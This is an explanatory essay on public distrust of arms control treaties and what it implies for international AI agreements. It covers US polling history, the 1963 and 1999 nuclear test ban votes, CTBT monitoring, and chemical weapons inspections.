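# Public distrust of arms control and the prospects for AI agreements

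## What distrust of treaties is and how it can affect an agreement

Arms control is the practice of limiting weapons by agreement between states that might otherwise use them on each other. An agreement may ban a weapon outright, cap how many each side may hold, or forbid a step such as testing. The United States joined more than 30 of these agreements between 1961 and 2001, according to the defence analyst Brad Roberts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (2001). Most agreements depend on verification, the process of gathering evidence and judging whether the parties are complying. The evidence comes partly from national technical means, which are a state's own remote ways of checking others, such as satellites and seismic sensors, and partly from on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors enter a party's facilities. Enforcement is the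 response to a breach, such as sanctions, withdrawal by the other side or military action, though sometimes there is no response.

Public cynicism about arms control is the belief that agreements will fail in practice, because the other side will break them, nobody can check them or nobody will enforce them. Cynics may still support an agreement. In June 1955 the National Opinion Research Center (NORC), an American survey organisation, asked people about a promise between the powers not to use nuclear weapons. About 40 percent thought that the United States should sign but that it could not count on the Russians to keep their agreements. When interviewers asked why they would sign anyway, some said there would be written guarantees, some said America could break the promise too if the Russians did, and some said it was worth trying. The poll is one of many that Graham (1989) collected for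 *The Politics of Failure*, a doctoral thesis on US opinion and nuclear arms control from 1945 to 1980.

People have the same mixed feelings about proposals to limit the most powerful AI systems by international agreement. An American can want a deal with China, expect China to cheat, and wonder whether anyone would detect it.

### Four different doubts

The most common doubt about treaties is that the rival will cheat. NBC and its polling partners asked Americans seven times between 1978 and 1985 whether they trusted the Russians to live up to agreements. Between 17 and 32 percent said they did, and between 59 and 74 percent said they did not. Yet in the late 1970s about 70 percent of Americans favoured negotiating with them on arms control.

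Expecting the other side to cheat is different from expecting the cheating to go undetected. In June 1979 a CBS/New York Times poll asked whether the Soviet Union would live up to SALT II, the new treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, and whether the United States would catch it if it tried to cheat. Hardly anyone knows enough to answer the second question. According to a history of verification from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), secrecy surrounds the methods, and most people could not assess the equipment for themselves even with full information. Their answers about detection therefore depend partly on whether they believe the experts.

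Another form of distrust is doubt that a detected violation would have consequences. Pollsters have rarely asked about it. The four decades of questions that Graham collected include dozens about trust in Moscow but hardly any about punishment. One exception is a question NORC asked in July 1946, just after the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. It asked whether, under the plan, the United Nations could punish a violator at once or the accused country could block any action against itself. NORC asked only the 29 percent of respondents who had heard of the plan.

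People may also distrust their own government or the inspecting body. Respondents to two 1978 polls were asked whether the United States would keep its side of a nuclear agreement. Graham found that public criticism of SALT II was closely associated with low confidence in the American negotiators. Inspections raise a further difficulty because they cover both sides. In March 1946, 75 percent of Americans wanted international teams to search any country for atomic bombs. NORC then asked those people whether they would still agree if searches of American property revealed how the bombs worked.

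Governments can cause this last kind of distrust themselves. Roberts traces some of it to the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxic weapons, the so-called yellow rain, in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The evidence failed to persuade many friendly governments, which concluded that Washington could not get its facts right. Roberts also notes that allies can find it more convenient to dispute evidence than to join sanctions.

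These beliefs do not always go together. Someone may be sure that satellites would detect an illegal missile silo, and equally sure that the White House would keep quiet about it to preserve good relations. Better satellites would not reduce that person's distrust.

### Reading the polls

An ordinary poll asks the same questions of a sample that resembles the population. With 1,000 respondents, chance alone can move a result by about three percentage points either way. A larger problem is that many people have never thought about the subject before the interviewer brings it up.

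Graham found that at least nine in ten Americans have known since 1945 that nuclear weapons exist, but only 43 percent knew that the United States and the Soviet Union had concluded any arms control treaty before 1987. Americans still know little about these treaties. In autumn 2023, Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2024) surveyed 1,000 US adults for *Americans support arms control talks with Russia and China* and asked about New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals. Only 15 percent knew what it dealt with, and about half had never heard of it. Given a list of possible answers, more than a third picked the right one, though some were presumably guessing. After the interviewers explained the treaty, 94 percent called it important for American security. Such opinions are real, but people formed them within seconds of hearing the explanation.

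When the same survey asked whether Washington should negotiate a replacement with Russia, 14 percent disagreed and the rest agreed. The results show no undecided respondents, although half the sample had just heard of the treaty for the first time. In March 1982, by contrast, the Los Angeles Times asked whether the Soviet Union could be trusted on nuclear weapons, "or haven't you heard enough". Some 17 percent said they trusted Moscow, 9 percent said they hadn't heard enough, and another 7 percent were unsure. A 1985 version of the poll shows no "haven't heard enough" option and has 23 percent trusting Moscow, though political events in the intervening three years may also explain the difference.

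Wording can change poll results substantially. In a New York Times/CBS poll from the early 1980s, 72 percent supported a freeze on US and Soviet nuclear arsenals, but only 30 percent supported one that would give the Soviets an advantage, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage*. Neither number is the true level of support. When asked the plain question, respondents presumably imagined a freeze that worked.

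Labels on survey results can also mislead. Peach's *What does the American public think about US nuclear weapons policy?* reports average support for three nuclear treaties from an annual University of Oklahoma survey, which described the treaties without naming them. The item Peach labels as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1970 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, asked about requiring the United States to eventually eliminate all its nuclear weapons. That is far more drastic than stopping their spread, and it got the least support of the three.

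Even professionals can mistake support for arms control in general for support for a particular treaty. Five NBC/AP polls in 1979 asked the same people about arms control talks in general and about SALT II. Support for talks held at around 70 percent, while support for the treaty started at no more than about 40 percent and then fell. President Carter's pollster had used support for arms control in general to forecast support for the treaty.

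Even a well-worded poll can't easily show that distrust causes opposition. Among opponents of new talks in the 2023 survey, the most common reason was that the other side would cheat, chosen by 29 percent in the case of Russia and 39 percent for China. But only 14 percent of the 1,000 respondents, about 140 people, were opponents, and someone who dislikes Russia for other reasons may cite cheating because it sounds more respectable.

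A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly varying what people are told. In an invented example, researchers describe a treaty to 2,000 people and tell a random half that inspectors will visit every site. If 60 percent of that half support the treaty, compared with 52 percent of the others, the sentence about inspectors raised support by eight points, give or take about four, because nothing else differs systematically between the groups. The gap does not show which belief changed. People who read about inspectors may conclude that cheats will get caught, or that a rival who lets inspectors in must be fairly honest, so researchers have to ask about each belief separately. The questionnaire also leaves out opposing politicians, who might call the inspections a sham.

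In a conjoint experiment, each person chooses between two proposed treaties whose features, such as inspection rules, penalties and membership, are drawn at random. Over thousands of choices, researchers can calculate how much more often people choose a treaty when it has a particular feature, such as automatic sanctions, averaged over every mixture of the other features. This method is good for ranking design choices, but it can't predict whether a treaty would win a majority, because people have to choose one treaty from every pair.

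### A worked example

The following calculation illustrates how the doubts combine. Its numbers are made up, and nobody has measured these quantities in a real voter.

Let a voter gain B = 10 if the rival complies with an agreement, and lose L = 20 if the rival cheats and nobody stops it. Having no agreement counts as zero, and so does cheating that someone detects and stops. The voter thinks the rival will comply with probability p, that cheating would be detected with probability d, and that detection would bring an effective response with probability e. The agreement is then worth

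pB − (1 − p)(1 − de)L

to this voter. The first part is the gain from honest behaviour. The second is the chance of cheating, times the chance that it succeeds, times the damage.

Suppose a cynic gives the rival a 30 percent chance of complying (p = 0.3) and has full faith in the response (e = 1). With no detection, the agreement is worth 3 − 14 = −11. If d rises to 0.9, the value becomes 3 − 1.4 = +1.6, and the cynic should support the treaty while still thinking the rival will probably cheat. The agreement breaks even at a detection chance of about 0.79.

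If d stays at 0.9 but the voter thinks there is only an even chance that anyone would act, e is 0.5 and the value drops to −4.7. More inspectors can't make the value positive, because d times e must reach 0.79 to break even and can't exceed 0.5 when e is 0.5. Even perfect detection would only raise the value to −4.

Distrust of one's own side works through the same terms. Suppose the experts announce a 90 percent chance of detection, and a voter who is fairly mildly suspicious of them discounts that figure by a fifth. The voter's own d is then 0.72, and even with e back at 1 the agreement is worth about −0.9, so the suspicion has wiped out the benefit of the monitoring.

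The 1955 respondents who wanted to sign with a country they didn't trust also fit this account. They reasoned that if the Russians broke the promise, we could break it too, which implies that L is small. If L = 4 in the example, the agreement is worth +0.2 even with no detection.

The formula leaves out at least two large things. First, inspection may deter cheating as well as reveal it, so p is not a fixed trait of the rival. If a 90 percent chance of getting caught raised p from 0.3 to 0.6, the agreement would be worth +1.6 even if e stayed at 0.5. Second, many people don't calculate at all and instead adopt the views of their party's leaders.

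### What follows detection

Whether inspection deters cheating depends on what a potential violator expects to happen after getting caught. Fred Iklé, then a strategist at the RAND Corporation and later head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, worked on this at the turn of the 1960s, when most of the debate concerned the technical means of detecting violations of a nuclear test ban. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator unless the expected consequences outweigh the expected gains. *After Detection – What?* (Iklé, 1961) is the better-known version of this argument.

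According to Roberts, Iklé considered the possible responses to a violation and found most of them weak. He thought world opinion was powerless partly because "memory is so short". Economic and political sanctions would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. They would also be hard to keep up, since the injured country might care more about its other policies toward the violator. Iklé thought sanctions were unlikely to be enough without military measures behind them.

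Iklé divided the military measures into two sorts. Restorative measures put the injured country back where it would have been without the agreement, for instance by resuming the tests it had given up. With punitive measures, the injured country drops the whole policy of negotiated restraint and spends more on its forces than it did before. If the worst outcome of cheating is a return to the starting point, a position Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even", a country has little to lose by cheating and is harder to deter.

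In the worked example, restoring the balance is enough to save the voter from the loss L, but it might not raise p, which rises only if a potential cheater expects to end up worse off. If e affects p in this way, doubt about enforcement hurts an agreement both by making cheating more damaging and by making it more likely.

Punishing a violation also burdens the country that responds. Iklé wrote of a "double sacrifice", heavier defence spending plus the risk of a faster arms race, and voters in that country have to accept both. Iklé therefore wanted evidence of a violation that the public would see as authoritative and impartial. A public that doubts the evidence won't support the response, and a rival who notices this has less reason to comply.

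Iklé was pessimistic, and critics of arms control have quoted the question ever since as if it had no answer. The debate over Soviet violations in the 1980s gave them evidence. Washington had detected a banned radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia and then argued at length over what to do, and Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* concluded that detection does not guarantee a swift response. Roberts is less pessimistic. By 2001 there were standing bodies to handle suspected violations, and the UN Security Council had become the last resort for several treaties. But agreements with many members can be harder to enforce because cheating may threaten only the cheat's neighbours. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in making North Korea comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and East Asian states showed little interest in making Iraq comply.

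### From opinion to treaty

Public distrust can affect a treaty only if public opinion influences the people who make treaties. Many scholars used to think it didn't. The political scientist Bernard Cohen interviewed American foreign policy officials and concluded in 1973 that the public had little direct influence on almost any of their decisions. Graham replied that Cohen had talked to the wrong people. Mid-level officials may well ignore the polls, but presidents read them, and some commissioned their own.

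Graham compared more than 500 surveys with government records on four initiatives: the plan for international control of atomic energy, the 1963 test ban, SALT I and its companion treaty limiting anti-missile defences, and SALT II. The thesis follows each initiative through four stages, and public opinion mattered more at some stages than at others.

Public opinion had a strong influence on the first stage, getting arms control onto the president's agenda. Graham argues that arms talks with Moscow became a permanent item by the early 1970s because about 70 percent of Americans wanted them. When Ronald Reagan dropped the subject in the early 1980s, a mass movement for a nuclear freeze formed, and it faded once he resumed talks. Opinion had less influence on the negotiations themselves, which specialists controlled. It mattered more again at ratification, the domestic step that binds a state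 to a treaty. In the United States, ratification needs the consent of two thirds of the senators voting, so opponents can block a treaty by persuading just over a third of them that doubts about it are reasonable. Implementation comes last and is never quite complete. Reagan's 1983 proposal for a missile shield was popular from the start, and it put heavy political pressure on the treaty limiting missile defences, eleven years after that treaty's signature.

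Graham also proposed a scale for how large a majority has to be before it sways policy.

| Share in favour | Graham's term | Usual effect on US policy |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | Plurality | Rarely influences decision-makers |
| 50–59% | Majority | A popular president can defy it, but gives opponents an opening |
| 60–69% | Consensus | Influences policy even against powerful officials |
| 70–79% | Preponderance | Moves the government and deters opponents from fighting the decision |
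| 80% and over | Virtual unanimity | Sweeps opposition aside |

The threshold for a consensus is near two thirds because of the Senate rule. The scale is a useful rough guide, but it rests on four cases in one country, and Graham calls the categories heuristic. A bigger problem is deciding which poll to apply it to. With 70 percent support for talks and 40 percent for SALT II, public support counts as preponderant on the first question but only as a plurality on the second. A government that considers only the more favorable poll will enter a ratification fight it is going to lose. By Graham's account, the Carter administration more or less did this.

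Three things mattered in Graham's cases: the size of the majority, how well each camp understood public opinion, and how skilfully it used that knowledge. Leaders often misread the public because they listen to the few people who write letters and join campaigns. During the 1969 debate over anti-missile defences, more Americans favoured building the system than opposed it, yet many in Congress came to believe that the country was against it.

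Graham and Smetana's team disagree about how easily politicians can change public opinion. Smetana and colleagues expect attitudes to shift easily in response to elite cues, the signals from politicians and experts that people use to form views on unfamiliar issues, and they think worries about cheating would be easy to exploit. Graham found that mass opinion on arms control was stable over decades and saw little sign that views spread from the educated to everyone else. According to research Graham cites, a president with approval above 50 percent can shift opinion by five to ten points, and an unpopular one can't shift it at all.

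Graham's test was poorly suited to detecting party loyalty. It used college graduates as a stand-in for people who follow foreign affairs, but a Republican can copy a Republican president without learning anything from a graduate. Graham did find some copying among partisans. Opinion on nuclear testing split sharply by party around the 1956 election, when the candidates disagreed about it. Richard Nixon's strongest supporters opposed SALT I at first and later supported it, which fits the theory that hawkish leaders can win support for agreements that dovish leaders cannot. Graham put that group at about a tenth of the population, which is small but enough to move a treaty from one row of the table to the next.

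## Nuclear test bans: the 1963 treaty that passed and the 1999 vote that failed

In September 1963 the US Senate approved the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, by 80 votes to 19. In October 1999 it rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which also forbids underground tests, with 48 senators in favour and 51 against. Polls found that more Americans supported each treaty than opposed it. The 1963 treaty passed even though most Americans did not trust the other main party, the Soviet Union, to keep an agreement.

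### Stopping alone and stopping together

In April 1957 Gallup asked whether the United States should stop nuclear testing if all other nations, including Russia, agreed to stop, and 64 percent said it should. A year later Gallup asked only whether the United States should stop, and 28 percent said yes. *American Public Supports Nuclear Weapons Test Ban*, a fact sheet from the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, which campaigned for a ban, plots both numbers on one chart, so support seems to collapse and then recover. A note beside the 1958 question mentions the launch of Sputnik, but the change in wording is a simpler explanation for the drop, since the 1958 question left out Russia.

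Graham reviewed 42 national and 18 state polls from the period and found two fairly stable opinions where other scholars had seen a single erratic one. Most people opposed stopping tests unilaterally but favoured stopping them by agreement. Two NORC questions from 1955 show the same respondents holding both opinions. About 15 percent wanted to stop hydrogen bomb tests regardless, and another 50 percent wanted to continue but thought an agreement by all countries to stop would be a good idea. Only 27 percent wanted to continue whatever the Russians offered.

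Most people who favoured a joint test ban probably did not expect the Russians to keep it. In July 1957 the Minnesota Poll described a Soviet proposal for a supervised pause in testing, and 80 percent of respondents said they could not count on Russia to comply. Gallup asked a similar question nationally in March 1963, and most respondents were again doubtful. Sixty-five percent of the public favoured a joint ban, so if Minnesotans were typical, at least 45 percent both favoured a ban and doubted that Russia would comply.

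In 1956, Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president, called for an end to large hydrogen bomb tests and often failed to make clear that the Russians would have to stop too. President Eisenhower, who had access to confidential State Department polls, attacked the idea as one-sided and insisted on strict verification. In Graham's reading, voters understood Stevenson's message and rejected it, although most would have backed a ban that bound both countries.

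The United States and the Soviet Union both stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty, but the Soviet Union abruptly started again in 1961. The United States followed within weeks, and 89 percent of Minnesotans approved. The episode confirmed the public's distrust of Moscow, but it also showed people what would happen if one side broke a pause. The Soviet tests were impossible to miss, and the United States responded by resuming its own, which is what Iklé called a restorative measure.

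### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris that instruments can detect thousands of miles away, so the United States and the Soviet Union could each monitor the other with its own equipment. An underground explosion may leave only a tremor, which could be mistaken for one of the Soviet Union's many earthquakes. In 1958 Eisenhower's science advisers reported that seismic instruments could verify a ban on underground tests. After hearing a brief summary, Eisenhower offered Moscow technical talks. The advisers had not mentioned that their conclusion rested on data from a single series of tests. When the RAND Corporation and the Livermore weapons laboratory reworked the problem, verification looked much harder, and Eisenhower became wary of pressing his own officials for a comprehensive ban.

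The proposed way to check for underground tests was to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors, but Soviet leaders regarded foreign inspectors as spies. By early 1963 the two sides disagreed only on the number of inspections. Washington wanted seven a year, Moscow offered two or three, and neither would move further. The treaty left out underground tests, which removed the need for inspectors, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains.

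Graham argues that decades of doubt about Soviet compliance created a political need for stricter verification than the intelligence agencies required. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, believed that the Americans were demanding inspections mainly to satisfy their own public. A private count in 1963 also found a comprehensive ban about ten votes short in the Senate. Public distrust therefore shaped the treaty by raising the verification required for a comprehensive ban beyond what Moscow would accept, without reducing support for a ban.

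Graham thinks that Kennedy could have sought a comprehensive ban. The president settled on a limited treaty before learning how strongly the public favoured a joint ban, and some advisers recalled that he later regretted it. Those recollections are weak support for Graham's view, and better polling probably would not have saved the comprehensive ban, because the public also wanted a joint ban to be verified and Khrushchev still would not have let inspectors in.

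### The summer of 1963

A week before the final talks opened in Moscow, *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, 1963) reported that 47 percent of Americans approved of a ban outright, 26 percent approved with conditions and 17 percent were opposed. The conditional supporters included 11 percent of the whole sample who wanted a ban if Russia kept its word and another 11 percent who wanted one only with inspection. Nearly all the opponents, 15 percent of the sample, said that Russia would break it. Altogether, 37 percent raised Soviet cheating or the need for inspection without prompting, and more than half of them still favoured a ban.

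By August the treaty had been signed, and Gallup asked the 77 percent of respondents who had heard of it whether the Senate should approve it. Of these, 63 percent said yes, 17 percent said no, and the rest were undecided. Six in ten of the opponents said they didn't trust the Russians. In September a Harris poll found unqualified approval at about 80 percent. Opinion had shifted considerably in two months, and most of the shift seems to have come from people dropping their conditions for approval.

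Americans did not need to trust Moscow to support the 1963 treaty, and their opinion of the Soviet government had not improved. In August the Minnesota Poll asked why Russia had signed. The most common answer was fear of China, at 28 percent, and 18 percent suspected some kind of trick. When Harris asked in November whether the treaty meant that Russia was now really more for peace, 73 percent saw no real change. In Christianity Today's *Test Ban*, a collection of church leaders' views, one evangelical official objected to the treaty, saying that Russia had broken 50 of its last 53 treaties.

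The proposed agreement had changed. In terms of the worked example, the Senate was considering a treaty with a high chance of detection (d) and a small loss from cheating (L). An atmospheric test would be easy to detect, and the United States could respond as it had in 1961. The polls can't prove that voters reasoned this way, but the treaty's terms would have reassured anyone who did. The treaty also let any party withdraw on three months' notice.

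Kennedy had more to offer the sceptics in the Senate and the armed forces. He promised the Joint Chiefs of Staff more underground testing and a standing ability to resume atmospheric tests, an early example of the concessions presidents make to win Senate consent. The United States did set off more nuclear explosions after the treaty than before it. Eisenhower and the Joint Chiefs endorsed the agreement, which presumably helped win over the conditional supporters.

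Graham's polls suggest that most of the public needed little persuading to support a joint ban, although the JFK Library credits Kennedy with persuading "a fearful public". About 23 senators regularly voted against the administration on related matters, and about a dozen more votes against the treaty could have defeated it. But the polls seem to have shown senators that summer how much support the ban had, and after that its opponents had nothing to gain from a long fight.

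Underground tests sometimes leaked radioactive debris across borders, which the 1963 treaty forbids. Graham counts many violations by 1989 but hardly any political controversy about them. Critics of arms control knew the treaty was popular and left the matter alone, which is somewhat at odds with the idea that the public insists on strict compliance.

### How the CTBT's monitoring works

The CTBT opened for signature in September 1996. It bans nuclear explosions of any size, anywhere, so it needed a way to detect underground tests, a problem the 1963 treaty had avoided. Verification begins with a worldwide network of 321 monitoring stations, which use four techniques.

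| Technique | Planned stations | What the stations record | Main use and weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Waves travelling through the ground | Finds underground explosions, but also records every earthquake |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound travelling through the oceans | Finds underwater explosions; sound carries so far in water that 11 stations are enough |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound too low for people to hear | Finds explosions in the atmosphere, but also records meteors and volcanoes |
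| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at half the stations, xenon gas | Can prove that an explosion was nuclear, but the evidence travels on the wind and may never escape from underground |

Suppose a country sets off a bomb in a deep shaft. Within minutes, seismic waves reach stations in the region, and then stations on other continents. The stations send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna, where computers compare arrival times to work out where and when the event happened. Analysts then check the result.

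Analysts must then rule out an earthquake. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward in every direction, whereas in an earthquake two masses of rock slide past each other. Explosions therefore produce strong compression waves and relatively weak surface waves. Depth also helps distinguish the two, because nobody can drill a test shaft 50 kilometres deep.

Days or weeks later, a radionuclide station downwind may pick up traces of xenon. Meteorologists run weather models backwards to see whether the gas could have come from the suspected site. The centre sends all of this to the member states, which decide whether it shows a nuclear test, because the organisation in Vienna does not make accusations.

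A state that remains suspicious can ask for an on-site inspection, which at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council must approve. Inspectors could then search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for leaking gas, small aftershocks and disturbed ground. The monitoring stations are already running, but inspections can't take place until the treaty enters into force. That requires ratification by 44 named countries, and nine of those ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia.

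The designers wanted the network to detect any explosion of about one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT), and in much of the world it can detect considerably smaller ones. It could still miss very small tests, or tests that a country muffles by firing them inside a large cavern. How much this matters depends on what a country could learn from a very small test, which the Senate debated.

### Why the Senate rejected it

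Before the vote, the treaty's supporters had good reason to think the public was with them. A national poll in January 1994 found 80 percent in favour of the president pushing for a test ban. In July 1998, about eight in ten voters in six states wanted the Senate to approve the CTBT. The Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers commissioned the six-state poll, which described a treaty with 140 other countries and mentioned no risks.

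Polls taken just after the vote showed weaker support for the treaty. Gallup (1999) asked each half of its sample a different version of the question. In the half choosing between ratifying the treaty and defeating it, 59 percent wanted to ratify it and 29 percent to defeat it. When the other half could also choose to withdraw the treaty and consider it later, 44 percent wanted to ratify it, 21 percent to withdraw it and 19 percent to defeat it. According to Pew Research Center's *Senate Test Ban Vote Little Noticed, Less Understood* (1999), 47 percent thought the rejection was a bad thing and 26 percent thought it was good.

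Going by the polls, public doubt can't explain the defeat. All but four Republican senators voted against the treaty, though Republican voters favoured it by 50 to 39 percent in Gallup's poll and split 37 to 37 in Pew's. But half of Pew's sample had not heard of the vote, and only 26 percent of Gallup's knew the result, so a senator could defy public support for the treaty at little risk.

This is a problem for Graham's thresholds, under which 80 percent support should overwhelm the opposition. Either the six-state poll overstated support or the scale works only when enough people are paying attention, and probably both are true.

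Pew also found a hint that a longer debate might have raised approval of the rejection. Among people who had heard something of the senators' reasons, 35 percent approved, compared with 21 percent of everyone else. Disapproval was about the same in both groups, at 49 and 45 percent. It looks as if the arguments moved some undecided people towards the treaty's opponents. But Republicans had followed the vote more closely than Democrats, so the difference in approval may only reflect a larger share of Republicans among those who had heard the reasons.

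Senators who opposed the treaty said that the United States could not be sure of its ageing warheads without testing them, that a signature would not stop other countries, and that the monitoring would miss cheating. According to the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports the treaty, defenders conceded at the Senate hearings that some low-yield tests might go undetected but argued that these would not matter militarily. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, focused on the warheads and the ban's permanence.

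What the opponents did next is a clue to how sincere these objections were. Most of them said that the United States should continue its own moratorium on testing, which dated from 1992, according to International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999), published two days after the vote. A moratorium binds only the United States and includes no verification, so it is an odd preference for someone whose main fear is undetected foreign cheating. It makes more sense for someone who worries about the warheads, because a president can end a moratorium at any time.

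Still, some doubts about compliance look real. Richard Lugar, a Republican who had worked hard for earlier arms control treaties, voted no and argued that the CTBT's enforcement provisions gave countries little reason to forgo testing. More seismic stations would not have resolved his doubt, because it was about what would happen after a test was detected.

Party strategy explains the timing of the defeat and probably its scale. *An Invitation to Struggle* (Bower, 2008) describes how Senator Jon Kyl quietly lined up votes against the treaty from the spring of 1999, while Democrats, unaware of this, publicly demanded a vote. Senator Byron Dorgan threatened to plant himself on the Senate floor "like a potted plant" until they got one. In late September the Republican leader, Trent Lott, offered a vote within days, after only ten hours of debate. Democrats had been so insistent that they could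 hardly refuse, and their leader, Tom Daschle, expected public support to win over moderate Republicans.

President Clinton had done little to build support for the test ban treaty before the 1999 vote. When supporters realised that they would lose, they tried to postpone the vote. Some opponents also wanted a delay, including the Republican John Warner, who worried about how other countries would interpret an outright rejection. The deal to postpone fell apart, and the Senate voted 55 to 45 along party lines to return to the treaty, according to International Information Programs' *Congressional Report*.

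Bower sees much of the opposition as revenge on a president whom the Senate had just failed to remove from office. That may be true of some senators, but not of Lugar or Warner. The treaty fell 19 votes short of the 67 it needed. Without Lott's manoeuvre it would most likely have sat in committee for years. The fairest verdict is that senators' doubts, about American warheads at least as much as about foreign cheating, kept the treaty short of two thirds, and that party strategy turned the shortfall into a public rejection. The public's own doubts had very little effect on the result.

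### Has detection changed anyone's mind?

Most of the monitoring network did not exist when the Senate voted in 1999. It has since detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. The 2006 explosion was smaller than a kiloton, and about two weeks later a station in northern Canada picked up traces of its xenon. The stations found no gas from the 2009 test, but they recorded the tremor clearly.

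Nobody seems to have measured whether this changed how many people believed a secret test would be detected, which would have required asking them before 2006 and again later. Pollsters instead asked whether the United States should take part in a treaty prohibiting test explosions worldwide. They used the same question in 2004 and 2012, and 87 and 84 percent were in favour. Support did not rise after the first two detections, but it was already too high to rise much.

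Two Yale doctoral students, Stephen Herzog and Jonathan Baron, ran a more detailed survey in autumn 2016, a few weeks after North Korea's fifth test. According to the Arms Control Association's summary, 70 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans wanted the Senate to approve the CTBT. About a fifth of respondents were undecided, and many asked for more information, including about verification. The drop since 2012 may be partly due to wording, because the 2016 question was about Senate approval and the earlier one was about taking part in the treaty. Herzog and Baron still concluded that support had probably weakened.

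In the 2016 survey, opponents' biggest worry was whether anyone could enforce the treaty. In 1963 opponents had mostly said that Russia would break it. The two surveys are not strictly comparable, since Harris recorded reasons in people's own words and the 2016 survey gave them a list to choose from. But if the difference is real, it would help explain why successful detection has won over so few doubters. North Korea gives them reason to worry about enforcement. Monitors detected every test and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons.

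Doubters also have good reason to be unimpressed by the detections, because North Korea announced its tests. Detecting an explosion that a government announces is weaker evidence than detecting one it tries to hide. Still, the network detected a blast of less than a kiloton on the other side of the world, which ought to count for something. A survey experiment that told half its sample about the 2006 detection could easily test whether it does.

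### Testing returns to politics

In November 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification of the CTBT. President Putin presented this as matching the United States, which had signed the treaty but never ratified it. Russia remained a signatory, kept its monitoring stations running and said that it would not test unless the United States did.

Two years later Donald Trump announced an order to start testing American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was not clear what this meant. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, an episode of their arms control podcast, that the instruction went to the Pentagon, which doesn't test warheads, and that later remarks by the vice president and the defence secretary did not clarify it. The energy secretary, whose department does handle warheads, said that the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Putin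 told Russian officials to draw up proposals for possible test preparations. Losey reported in *Experts* (2025), for Defense News, that experts agreed other countries would follow if the United States resumed full tests, and would get a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge.

The 2016 survey is too old to show what Americans think of renewed testing now. The best guide may be 1961 and 1962, the last time a president had to decide whether to resume testing while pollsters kept asking the public about it. After the Soviet Union resumed testing, more people at first opposed than supported American tests in the atmosphere, but within about four months a clear majority supported them. If that pattern still holds, opinion on renewed testing will depend largely on whether people believe that a rival has already started.

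That belief is now in dispute. In February 2026 the State Department accused China of a secret nuclear test in June 2020. Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty's organisation in Vienna, replied that its monitoring network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion then. The network had recorded two tremors, 12 seconds apart, that were too small for it to identify their cause. China denied the charge. Most people will have to decide whether to trust the State Department or the treaty's organisation. Inspectors could look for evidence at the Chinese site, but they can't go until the treaty enters into force, and neither China nor the United States has ratified it.

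## Chemical weapons: the 1997 ratification and Syria's disarmament

Unlike the test ban, the Chemical Weapons Convention is in force, and its inspectors have worked inside member states since 1997. Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the treaty. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up a large declared arsenal, but it hid other weapons and kept using poison gas in its civil war. Inspectors found some of the hidden weapons in 2026, after rebels overthrew the government.

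### Declarations and inspections

Verification starts with a declaration, due within 30 days of joining the Convention, that lists a state's chemical weapons, the plants that made them and the civilian factories that handle certain chemicals. It includes civilian factories because some ordinary chemicals can be made into weapons. Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of some pen inks, can be turned into mustard gas in one reaction. The Convention sorts such chemicals into three lists by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Chlorine is on none of the lists because it is so common in industry, but using it to gas people still violates the Convention.

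The American Chemical Society (ACS) describes three kinds of inspection. Routine inspections cover weapons facilities and chemical factories. Challenge inspections can take place at short notice anywhere in a member state that another member suspects of cheating. Inspectors can also investigate an alleged chemical attack.

In a routine inspection, OPCW staff compare a site with its declaration. Suppose a government declares 20 tonnes of mustard gas at a depot and keeps another five in a barn. The inspectors can weigh the containers at the depot, test samples and seal the building, and everything will match. They have no reason to visit the barn. They may still learn that something is missing, for instance if records show that the factory bought enough ingredients for 25 tonnes. They would then know that the declaration is wrong but not where to look. Inspectors were in roughly this position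 with Syria for ten years.

A challenge inspection could reach the barn, because any member can name a site and ask the OPCW to inspect it. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours. Under the test ban treaty, an inspection needs votes in favour to go ahead, so an accused state's friends can block it much more easily. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the accused state cover sensitive equipment unrelated to the accusation, but the state must let inspectors into the site within four and a half days of their arrival in the country, and they can monitor what leaves in the meantime.

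No government has requested a challenge inspection. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Convention in the treaty's first five years but never asked for one. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, discussed requesting one in response to a 2018 gas attack that killed about 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma, and called this "uncharted territory". Governments probably hold back partly because an accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site. Also, if the weapons are already gone, the inspectors will report that they found nothing, and the violator can cite that report in its defense.

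### The 1997 ratification fight

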